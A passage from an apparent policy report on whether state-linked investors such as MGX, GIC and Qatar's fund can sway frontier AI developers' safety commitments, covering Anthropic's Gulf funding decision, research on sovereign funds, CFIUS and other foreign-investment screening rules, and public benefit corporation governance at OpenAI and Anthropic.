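A better test would follow each company over time instead of comparing scores at one moment. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, according to the changelog that Anthropic publishes with it. A researcher could collect every dated version from every developer and ask raters, who would not know the company or the date, whether each revision was looser or tighter than the last. The next step would be to set the revisions against three other timelines:

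| Explanation | Timeline to compare | Pattern we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Start and end of each funding round | Outside-funded developers loosen before rounds close; parent-funded developers do not change at those dates |
| Competition | Rivals' major releases | Developers with every kind of funder loosen soon afterwards |
| Rising cost of the promise | Dates when a developer's own models approached its thresholds | Each developer loosens as its own models get close |

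The versions are mostly public, though Stelling and colleagues complain that many companies do not explain what they changed or why. California's law should help, because it now requires large developers to publish their reasons when they change a framework. The dates of funding talks are harder to obtain, since companies usually announce a round only when it closes. Those dates matter because a manager worried about investors would act during the talks.

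The study would also need evidence of what developers do, because a weaker framework does not always mean less caution. OpenAI had loosened its framework before 2026 and still paused some of its training twice that year. For each major model, researchers would want to know whether anyone shortened the tests after they began. Developers have these records, but no law requires them to publish them all.

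## State-linked funds as investors in AI developers

State-linked funds now own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Comparing developers by their main source of money groups these funds with venture firms, but a government may want things from an AI company that a venture firm does not. Investment screening law covers some of these stakes.

### Who owns what

The most active investor is MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched in 2024 with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. According to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, MGX has backed three competing developers. Its investment in OpenAI's March 2026 round was its fifth follow-on investment in the company.

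GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, announced that it had led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with Coatue, after investing significantly in the previous round (GIC, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists MGX as one of five other firms that co-led the round. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 round and invested again in May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

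Saudi Arabia's main stake is in xAI. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, said in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in the company. The venture arm of the state oil company Aramco also joined a 2024 funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese developer.

| State-linked investor | Government | Developer | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | $6.6 billion (2024); $122 billion (March 2026, co-led); autumn 2026 |
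| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | $30 billion (February 2026, co-led); $65 billion (May 2026); November 2026 listing |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | xAI | $20 billion (January 2026) |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic | $13 billion (September 2025); $65 billion (May 2026) |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | $13 billion (September 2025); $30 billion (February 2026, led with Coatue); $65 billion (May 2026, co-led) |
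| Temasek | Singapore | OpenAI, Anthropic | $122 billion (March 2026); $65 billion (May 2026) |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion of its own money (2026) |
| Bpifrance | France | Mistral | €1.7 billion (September 2025) |
| City-owned investors from Hangzhou and Zhuhai | China | Zhipu | Separate investments in March 2025 |

Except for Humain's, the sums in the table are totals for whole rounds, and the funds' own contributions were much smaller. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) names eight investors, including MGX, that were to supply about $10 billion together. If they had split it equally, MGX would have provided about 1% of the $122 billion round it "co-led".

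Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson put the fund's paper profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion on the first day of trading. Anthropic was then worth just under $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The profit alone is about 1.1% of that value, so MGX's stake must be somewhat larger. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of 15 key backers, includes only one state fund, GIC.

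State-linked funds have published little about their rights as investors. Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to business partners such as the cloud companies, so state funds may own voting shares. MGX certainly does, because it bought shares in the listing, where Anthropic offered the public only shares with one vote each. Those votes give holders little power compared with the founders' special share. Nobody has reported a state-linked fund holding a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic.

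### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

Anthropic first had to decide whether to accept Gulf investors because the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX had bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021, and its administrators put the stake, by then about 8%, up for sale. In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. According to The Block, one of CNBC's sources said Anthropic executives had cited national security.

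The exclusion covered only part of the Gulf. CNBC's sources said Anthropic did not plan to object to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and a Mubadala company then bought the largest block of FTX's Anthropic shares for about $500 million. The shares carried no voting rights, and the money went to FTX's creditors, so the sale made Abu Dhabi a shareholder without making Anthropic depend on it for cash.

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message and published parts of it on 21 July. His main reason was the amount of capital available. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he estimated the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money.

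Amodei also argued that refusing alone would achieve little. Anthropic had wanted a rule barring all American developers from building large data centres in the Gulf. No such rule existed, and he described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments. He saw no contradiction in wanting a ban for everyone and then, when that failed, reluctantly doing some of what competitors did. Seven months later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

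Anthropic's CEO also acknowledged that taking investment from authoritarian regimes would "enrich dictators", which he called a real downside. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He expected to be accused of hypocrisy because he had written in 2024 that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

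Amodei's more interesting objection concerned dependence. He wanted the investment to be "purely financial", with no say over the company, but expected the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" to give the funds "some soft power". He also worried that the largest sums might be unavailable without further concessions. This is the funding-dependence route, and Amodei described it when the company he led was about to take it. In terms of the earlier inequality, he expected the funds to raise Δp even without votes.

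Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government with physical control over the machines could use them for military power or to pressure democracies. He thought selling shares did not carry the same danger.

The Qatari fund invested six weeks after the message became public, and MGX followed in a round that closed in February 2026. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic needed their money. Its last valuation before the message was $61.5 billion, and Amodei could not have known that the company would raise about $187 billion in its next three rounds and its listing. By November, investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to Gulf News. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part, but Anthropic could probably have filled the offering without any Gulf fund. Its case for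 needing the money was much stronger in 2025 than at the end of 2026.

### What a government may want besides profit

Gulf governments have been open about wanting computing capacity. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and Emirati access to advanced American chips. In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. Bloomberg reported that Washington approved the first large Nvidia licences that autumn after the UAE promised matching investment. The investment and the chips were part of the same deal, but the deal was between governments and did not require investment in a particular developer.

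MGX was one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build on the Abu Dhabi campus, and said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Dina reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI again sought Emirati money and computing capacity at the same time. No published document makes the shares conditional on the data centres, but the same government was behind both negotiations, so neither side would have needed to write down any link.

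Saudi Arabia's dealings with xAI followed a similar course. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans to build a data centre of more than 500 megawatts in the kingdom and to deploy Grok, xAI's chatbot, widely there. Three months later, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI.

France has used public money to keep computing capacity in the country. Varghese reports that Mistral, MGX and the French state bank Bpifrance plan to build up to three gigawatts near Paris through a joint venture, Campus AI, with priority access for Mistral. Chinese cities often invest in companies to attract jobs and suppliers, and Zhipu said the money from Hangzhou would help it expand in the surrounding region.

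All of these terms concern where machines are located and who can use them, and none mentions a safety test or a release date. A large data centre can still affect a safety commitment if the developer has promised to protect its models from theft by governments, because the developer must copy a model's weights onto the machines that run it.

Softened criticism of an investor is harder to document because no contract records it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points to a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and described how China's government uses it for censorship and repression, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company. Biddle treats this as a double standard.

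The omission could be a case of anticipation, but it also has an innocent explanation: the paper was about competition with China, the only authoritarian country with developers close to the frontier. A better test is whether Anthropic stopped making criticisms it had made before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei still warned that undemocratic governments might seize large data centres on their territory, though he ranked this danger well below the danger from China. Qatar was already a shareholder, and the round that MGX co-led closed the next month. So Gulf investment had not stopped him from raising the subject, at least by then.

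### Research on sovereign funds as shareholders

Since sovereign wealth funds bought into Western banks during the 2007–08 crisis, finance researchers have studied whether the funds behave like ordinary investors. The best-known result comes from *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015), which compared how listed companies' share prices moved when sovereign funds and private financial investors announced stakes. Prices rose in both cases, but by less for sovereign funds, a difference the paper calls a discount.

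The companies' return on assets and sales growth also declined over the following three years. The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that political influence lowers a company's value.

Kotter and Lel (2011) reached a milder conclusion in *Friends or Foes?* They found that sovereign funds tend to choose large companies in financial difficulty and have no substantial long-run effect on their performance or governance, which suggests that the funds resemble passive institutions. A struggling company may decline whoever buys its shares, so the funds' choice of targets could also explain some of the later decline in the 2015 study, but Bortolotti and colleagues tested for this and report that it does not explain their results.

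Passive funds can still choose their investments for political reasons. *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) found that sovereign wealth funds favoured countries with which their own governments had weaker relations, which is odd for an investor that only wants safe returns. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments and the US Political Process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) found that the funds were drawn to American companies that make campaign contributions. In both studies, politics affects which shares a fund buys, but neither shows that the fund then tells the company what to do.

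In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) studied private deals, which are closer to the AI funding rounds. They found that funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home and bought into industries where prices were high and then fell. Funds that relied on outside managers did the opposite. Political involvement may therefore make a fund a worse investor even if no one plans to use the fund for influence.

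MGX, which is chaired by a national security adviser, resembles the strictly controlled funds in the 2015 study, but it lacks the board seats and large stakes that went with the biggest discounts. Varghese reports that it also raised $49 billion from investors for its first fund, and any of them outside the Abu Dhabi government have reason to insist on profit. None of this research measures safety, and a fall in sales growth is a poor proxy for it because a company that tested its products for longer might show the same fall.

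### Small stakes or useful access

These funds have arguably gained very little influence. They own small stakes in companies whose founders, trustees or nonprofit parents control the main decisions, and other investors are eager to take their place. A fund that withdrew because of a delayed release would probably be easy to replace.

The funds have also behaved like patient shareholders. GIC is staying invested in Anthropic after the listing, and MGX bought more shares. MGX said its money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" at Anthropic, Varghese reports. Such a statement is easy to make, but it would be awkward for MGX to complain about safety spending later.

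The other reading is based on a data centre being harder to replace than a shareholder. Suppose the same government also controls the land, power and permits for a gigawatt of computing, and losing that capacity would cost the company $5 billion. The managers in the earlier hypothetical example, who would accept an expected loss of up to $500 million to finish their tests, would cut the tests short if they thought a delay raised the probability of losing the capacity by more than 10 percentage points. Through MGX, Abu Dhabi is becoming a supplier as well as an owner. MGX has bought Aligned Data Centers with partners and owns shares in SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic. Amazon and Google are also both suppliers and owners, on a much larger scale.

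Access to information may matter too. In October, MGX's directors discussed strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but the figures could have come from press reports. Under OpenAI's rule, as Altman described it in court, investors lose access to confidential information if they make more than passive investments in competitors. MGX co-led a round at Anthropic in February 2026 and one at OpenAI in March. The public record does not show whether OpenAI regarded the Anthropic investment as passive or MGX invested in OpenAI without that access.

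Each reading may be right about different companies. Anthropic took Gulf money while Amodei was still opposing Gulf training clusters, so the funds can withhold little from it except future investment. OpenAI and xAI combined Gulf money with infrastructure in the investors' countries, so these companies have more to lose from a dispute with the funds.

### Whether a state-linked investor has changed a safety commitment

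There is no public evidence that a state-linked investor has changed a safety commitment at any frontier developer. There are no reports of such an investor demanding a change and no known contract terms about testing or release, and no former employee has publicly described such pressure.

The timing looks most suspicious at Anthropic. Its funding round led by GIC and co-led by MGX closed on 12 February 2026, and its safety policy without the promise to pause alone took effect on 24 February. No one has produced evidence connecting the two, and the timing is better explained by Anthropic's models approaching a danger threshold. On 26 February, the company refused the Pentagon's terms, which is some evidence that its new shareholders had not made it timid.

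Anthropic did change its policy on whose money to accept. It excluded Saudi buyers in 2024 on security grounds, then invited Qatari and Emirati investment in 2025 because it wanted the capital. The earlier policy was a limit the company had set itself for reasons related to safety, though it was not a safety commitment like a promised test or a ban on a use. By Amodei's account, the pressure to loosen it came from competition for capital, before any of the new investors could ask for anything.

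The lack of evidence that Gulf funds have constrained developers' safety commitments is less reassuring than it would be for Microsoft, because a court made Microsoft's private messages with OpenAI public, while no lawsuit has disclosed correspondence between a developer and a Gulf fund. If a conflict arises, it may well be over security. To serve customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to store copies of its model weights in a country whose government is also a shareholder, and its safeguards against theft by states would have to work against that government.

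## What foreign-investment screening catches and misses

Many governments review foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and some also review small stakes. The most important reviewer for frontier AI is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), because most of the leading developers are American. The Treasury chairs the committee, and its other members include the departments of State, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and War (still called Defense in law). By law, the committee considers only whether a deal threatens national security.

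### Control and smaller stakes

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business, whatever the industry. Under the federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR), an investor has control if it can decide important matters through votes, board seats, contracts or other means, even if it never uses that power. In the regulation's examples, a foreign company with 9% of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives has control, but a company with 13% and one of seven board seats does not. Common investor protections, such as the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution, do not amount to control by themselves.

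Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some non-controlling stakes, but only in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, such a stake is covered if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say, other than through ordinary shareholder votes, in important decisions about that technology, infrastructure or data.

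In the 2020 text of its rules, the U.S. Treasury defined having a say in a company's important decisions broadly enough to include the right to advise a decision-maker. It listed research budgets, cybersecurity rules and strategic partnerships among those decisions. A foreign fund that a developer had to consult about its research budget could therefore come under review even if the fund had no vote on it.

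The definition of technical information excludes financial results and bare notices that the company has reached a development milestone. A foreign investor would come under review for access to a controlled technology's design, but not for receiving weekly revenue reports like those the FTC found in one cloud company's partnership.

Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for an exemption from the rules on smaller stakes. Singapore and the Gulf states, whose funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are not among the eligible countries.

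### Whether a model developer counts as sensitive

Critical technologies are mostly items on American export-control lists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of the most capable closed models under export controls, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. A frontier model's capability therefore does not automatically make it a critical technology.

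A large developer probably qualifies through its data instead. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, cover businesses that have collected certain kinds of identifiable data, such as health information, on more than a million people in the past year. A business that tailors its products to national security agencies does not have to meet that threshold. Many people discuss their health with ChatGPT and Claude, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered versions of their products to such agencies.

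What CFIUS can review depends partly on which category a developer falls into. A board or observer seat brings a foreign stake within its reach whichever category applies. Access to technical information does so only if the information concerns critical technology or infrastructure, and involvement in decisions does so only if the decisions concern critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. If a developer is sensitive solely because of its data, a foreign investor could therefore have a right to be consulted about a model's release date without bringing its stake under review. A right to decide the date might amount to control.

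### A 3% stake with and without an observer

Suppose a state-owned fund pays $30 billion for 3% of a hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion. The fund's home country is not exempt, and the developer holds enough personal data to count as sensitive. The fund gets ordinary voting shares, regular financial statements and the right to buy more shares in later rounds.

CFIUS cannot review this purchase unless the parties designed it to evade the law. The fund may have bought the shares to win favour for a data centre at home, but the rule for minority stakes depends on an investor's rights, not its motives.

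A year later the developer lets the fund send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and the fund buys no more shares. The regulations treat this change in rights as a new transaction, which CFIUS can review even if the fund's original $30 billion purchase escaped review. One of their examples involves a 10% shareholder that later gains the right to appoint a director. Another example, in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, treats a 4% stake with an observer as reviewable.

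| What the fund has besides its 3% | Can CFIUS review it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, accounts and the right to buy more shares | No | None of these rights brings a minority stake within reach |
| An observer on the board | Yes | Board access in a sensitive business is enough |
| A right to be consulted on a model's release date | Only if the model is a critical technology | The rule covers decisions about sensitive technology, infrastructure and data |
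| A veto over dismissing the chief executive | Yes | This is control, even at 3% |

The parties might not have to tell CFIUS about the observer. A fund in which one foreign government holds at least 49% must file if it is buying 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business. Foreign investors must also file, whatever the size of their stake, if they gain control or one of the three rights in a business whose critical technology could not be exported to them without an American licence. Otherwise filing is voluntary, though CFIUS may ask about the deal.

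If CFIUS objected, it could require a government-approved observer or restrict communications between the fund and the developer. The fund could also give up the observer seat and keep its 3% stake. Managers who hoped for the fund's money in the next round would still have the same reason to please it. Removing the observer leaves Δp in the earlier inequality unchanged.

### Time limits, outcomes and penalties

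Parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances, and the president has 15 days to decide on any deal it refers. A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days, but parties who need more time can withdraw it, with the committee's permission, and file again. Gaps in government funding also pause these deadlines.

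CFIUS may clear a deal outright, or clear it after the parties accept a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions. The parties may also abandon the deal, or the president may prohibit it and order the investor to sell. CFIUS normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled the government or seriously broke their agreement. It can review an unreported deal even after the money has changed hands.

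Mitigation agreements can set detailed conditions. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS lists limits on sharing intellectual property, separate computer networks, government-approved directors and outside audits. It also mentions an agreement that followed a new review of a deal the president had prohibited. The description matches Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which gave the US government a "golden share" with vetoes over matters such as moving the company's headquarters.

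The penalties used to be small for large investors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.901 Penalties and damages* (2022) set a maximum fine of $250,000 for each false statement in a filing. A rule that took effect in December 2024 raised the limit to $5 million. For parties who skip a mandatory filing or break a mitigation agreement, the maximum is now $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

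### What happened to the deals of 2025

Parties filed slightly fewer full notices and more declarations in 2025 than in 2024. CFIUS published most of the figures below in August 2026. The number of site visits in 2024 comes from Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
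| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |
| Visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |

CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices in 2025, or about 12% of that year's total. It cleared 15 of those deals under mitigation agreements. Most of the other measures were temporary or applied to deals that the parties were abandoning. At the end of the year, it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, including those from earlier years.

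The parties filed again after 51 of the 61 withdrawals, usually because they wanted more time to consider conditions. They abandoned three deals for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or they would not accept the ones it proposed. The president prohibited two more, so nine deals failed on security grounds. At least 37 notices were refilings of others from the same year, so there were at most 170 separate deals, of which at least about one in twenty failed on security grounds.

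Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a law firm that advises on such deals, argues that severe outcomes are now more common than at any time since Congress reformed the system in 2018. Presidents issued a total of four decisions in 2024 and 2025 and none in the three years before, which supports this claim. Withdrawals are weaker evidence, because parties withdrew about 30% of notices in 2022, slightly more than in 2025. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes some of the 2025 changes to the long government shutdown that autumn, which probably led more parties to withdraw and refile.

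CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. An unreported stake in a well-known AI developer would be easy to find, but a side letter giving the investor an observer or access to technical staff would not.

The figures do not show how many deals involved AI, because the industry codes have no category for it. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices in 2025 and 61 over three years. Of the 61, 42 were in finance, information and services, the group that includes software. The total is high for a small country and shows that Emirati investors regularly deal with the committee, but it does not show whether any of the notices concerned OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

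The law also lets CFIUS excuse a state-linked fund from the mandatory filing on large stakes if the fund has cooperated with CFIUS before and shows that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

### A faster route for trusted investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes it as tougher on Chinese investment and more welcoming to allied investors who avoid partnering with America's adversaries. The policy also favoured mitigation agreements with concrete steps that companies can complete by a set date. Such agreements suit the sale of a sensitive business unit better than a lasting ban on an investor's access to model weights.

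The Treasury began a pilot of its Known Investor Program in 2025. Participating investors give CFIUS information about themselves in advance so that it can review their later deals faster. The Treasury asked for public comments in early 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the full programme should start in 2027.

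Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* explains that the proposed tests concern an investor's history with CFIUS, its compliance record and its distance from adversary countries. A Gulf fund could pass them by limiting its Chinese ties, whatever it wanted from the companies it invested in. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) notes that the programme and three related changes alter neither what CFIUS can review nor its security standard. The observer in the 3% example would still have to meet that standard, though perhaps sooner.

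Outside groups worry about who is behind a trusted investor. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German-registered drug company that wanted to buy another German firm with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, Swift and Soh (2026) welcome a faster route but call for more transparency and for reviews of a wider range of deals.

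A separate American programme covers American investment in AI and other technologies in countries such as China. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* sets out proposed changes to that programme. The programme does not govern who may own shares in an American developer.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022 with AI among its 17 sensitive sectors. A buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company in these sectors pass 25%, 50% or 75%. Ministers can also review a smaller stake, in any sector, if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy. British competition officials applied the same test when they found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI.

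The 3% fund would not have to notify anyone in Britain. Ministers could review its stake only if the observer seat and the fund's other ties to the company together gave it material influence, whereas in the United States the seat alone would be enough for a review. But the British law also covers British buyers, so a cloud company would not be exempt for being British. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals and issued 17 final orders, which block a deal or attach conditions.

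The European Union has no equivalent of CFIUS. Under a 2019 regulation, member states share information about foreign deals and the European Commission can give an opinion, but each government makes its own decision. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on a revised regulation. It would require every country to screen foreign investment and would set a common minimum list of sectors that includes AI. National governments would still make the final decision. France, where Mistral is based, generally screens a non-European investor's minority stake in a private company only if it reaches 25% of the votes, so a 3% stake would be far below the threshold.

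### AI deals that came to light

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a small American company that designed AI chips, and Sam Altman was among its backers. Prosperity7 had led Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. The government published no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials objected to the fund's rights, its access to chip designs or its links with China. The case shows that CFIUS will undo a state-linked fund's minority investment well after the money has arrived, though Rain designed chips and did not develop frontier models.

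Cerebras, another American maker of AI chips, is a further example of the kind of influence that screening removes. The Abu Dhabi company G42 planned to buy $335 million of its shares, and the two companies notified CFIUS. Reuters reported in October 2024 that they had then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, which Cerebras argued did not need a review. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that it had resolved the matter with CFIUS.

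The change removed G42's votes, but G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer and supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. A company that dependent on one customer would think carefully before refusing its requests, whatever kind of shares the customer held. CFIUS may have judged that the remaining dependence posed no threat to national security, but Cerebras could still satisfy the screening system while G42 kept most of its influence.

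In January 2026 China's commerce ministry also announced that it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Meta had agreed the previous month to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, which makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. A developer that buys companies or raises money across borders may therefore need to satisfy several governments that define national security differently.

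None of these cases involved a dispute about a safety commitment. They concern who may own a company or gain access to its technology.

### Influence outside the reach of screening

The American rules partly support the case that investors can influence a company without owning much of it. Officials decided that access to technical information, a board observer seat or a right to give advice could matter enough to justify a review, even when the investor's stake is very small. This is an informed legal judgement about risk, and it does not show how often a company with a foreign observer decides differently from one without.

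The rules are much weaker against funding dependence. An investor can learn that a company has met a revenue target without receiving any technical information, so CFIUS may have no ground to review a tranche of funding tied to such a target unless its conditions are so strict that they amount to control. Yet a large tranche can put far more pressure on a developer than a board observer could.

State money can also reach a developer through a fund that someone else manages. In one example in the regulations on eCFR, a foreign investor sits on such a fund's advisory board. Its indirect stake in the company is outside the rules on minority investments if it does not control the fund and has no access to the company's technical information, no board rights and no say in the company's decisions. These limits protect the company from direct interference. But a manager who wants a foreign government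 to invest in its next fund has its own reason to avoid offending that government.

CFIUS usually has no authority over contracts for computing, because they do not give the supplier a stake in an American business. If OpenAI serves customers from a cluster in Abu Dhabi, American export controls apply to the chips, but CFIUS does not review the arrangement as an investment in OpenAI, even if it gives the government there leverage over the company.

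American foreign-investment screening does not cover domestic investors. If a Gulf fund had negotiated the technical access that the FTC found in the cloud partnerships, and the developer made critical technology, the fund's stake would have come under national security review. The stakes of Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not, because the companies are American, even though their influence over a developer may be greater than any state fund's.

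Screening is also limited to national security risks, which are only some of the risks that safety commitments address. If a foreign fund with a reviewable stake pressed a developer to shorten its tests for biological weapons risks, CFIUS might well treat that as a security problem. It would have less reason to object if the fund pressed the developer to publish less about its models' harm to children, or to release a chatbot before its safety team had finished its work. A mitigation agreement could protect a safety team's budget, as the US Steel agreement protected American plants, but no public agreement with an AI developer does so.

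Screening can also work against a safety commitment, because it gives the US government leverage over developers that want foreign money. The Department of War, which sits on CFIUS, threatened Anthropic over its limits on military use in the same month that the company took money from state-linked funds. A department that considers such limits a danger to the country could object to a company's foreign investors. There is no report that it did so, and CFIUS must base any conditions on an analysis of the risk that the deal itself creates. But the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed, so the public might never learn of such an objection.

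## Boards and charters that shield safety decisions from investors

American foreign-investment screening law does not apply to domestic investors such as Amazon and Microsoft, so a developer that wants to keep its shareholders out of safety decisions has to do so through its own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a governance firewall, meaning a rule or body that keeps certain decisions away from people with a financial stake in them. Both companies use the same legal form, but they give different groups the power to choose directors.

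### What a public benefit corporation changes

Both are public benefit corporations, a form Delaware has offered since 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on good causes, but they generally have to justify the spending as good for shareholders in the long run. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

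The difference matters when caution is expensive. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. He said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

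The public benefit corporation form allows directors to put safety ahead of investors' returns but seldom forces them to. Under the Delaware statute, a decision balancing these interests is lawful if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A board would probably meet this test whether it released a risky model after serious discussion or held the model back. Delaware's courts have rarely judged how directors struck this balance, so boards and their critics have few rulings to guide them.

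Delaware allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company to sue over the balance, so someone harmed by the company's product cannot sue on this ground. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. OpenAI is private and worth about $1.25 trillion, so 2% of it would cost $25 billion. At Anthropic, about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83 would be enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for a shareholder to sue, whether that shareholder wants more caution or faster releases.

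A company can also give up its public benefit status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for this, but since 2020 board approval and a simple majority of shareholders have been enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold. xAI dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation without announcing it. The strength of a public benefit charter therefore depends largely on who elects the directors and who controls the shareholder vote.

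### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders. Since the restructuring of October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company. Fried and Reiter explain that the foundation appoints every director and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block company actions related to safety and security. According to the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

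On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must ignore investors' interests entirely, a much stronger duty than balancing them against other interests. In the earlier inequality, a director should therefore leave out lost revenue and damage to the next funding round, to the extent that shareholders bear those losses.

The director may still believe that OpenAI cannot carry out its mission without enough money to stay at the frontier. The director would then have to weigh the funding round again, as part of serving the mission. In Weiss's hypothetical, a board that cared only about social value gave in to an investor for this reason.

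The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The terms gave the foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.

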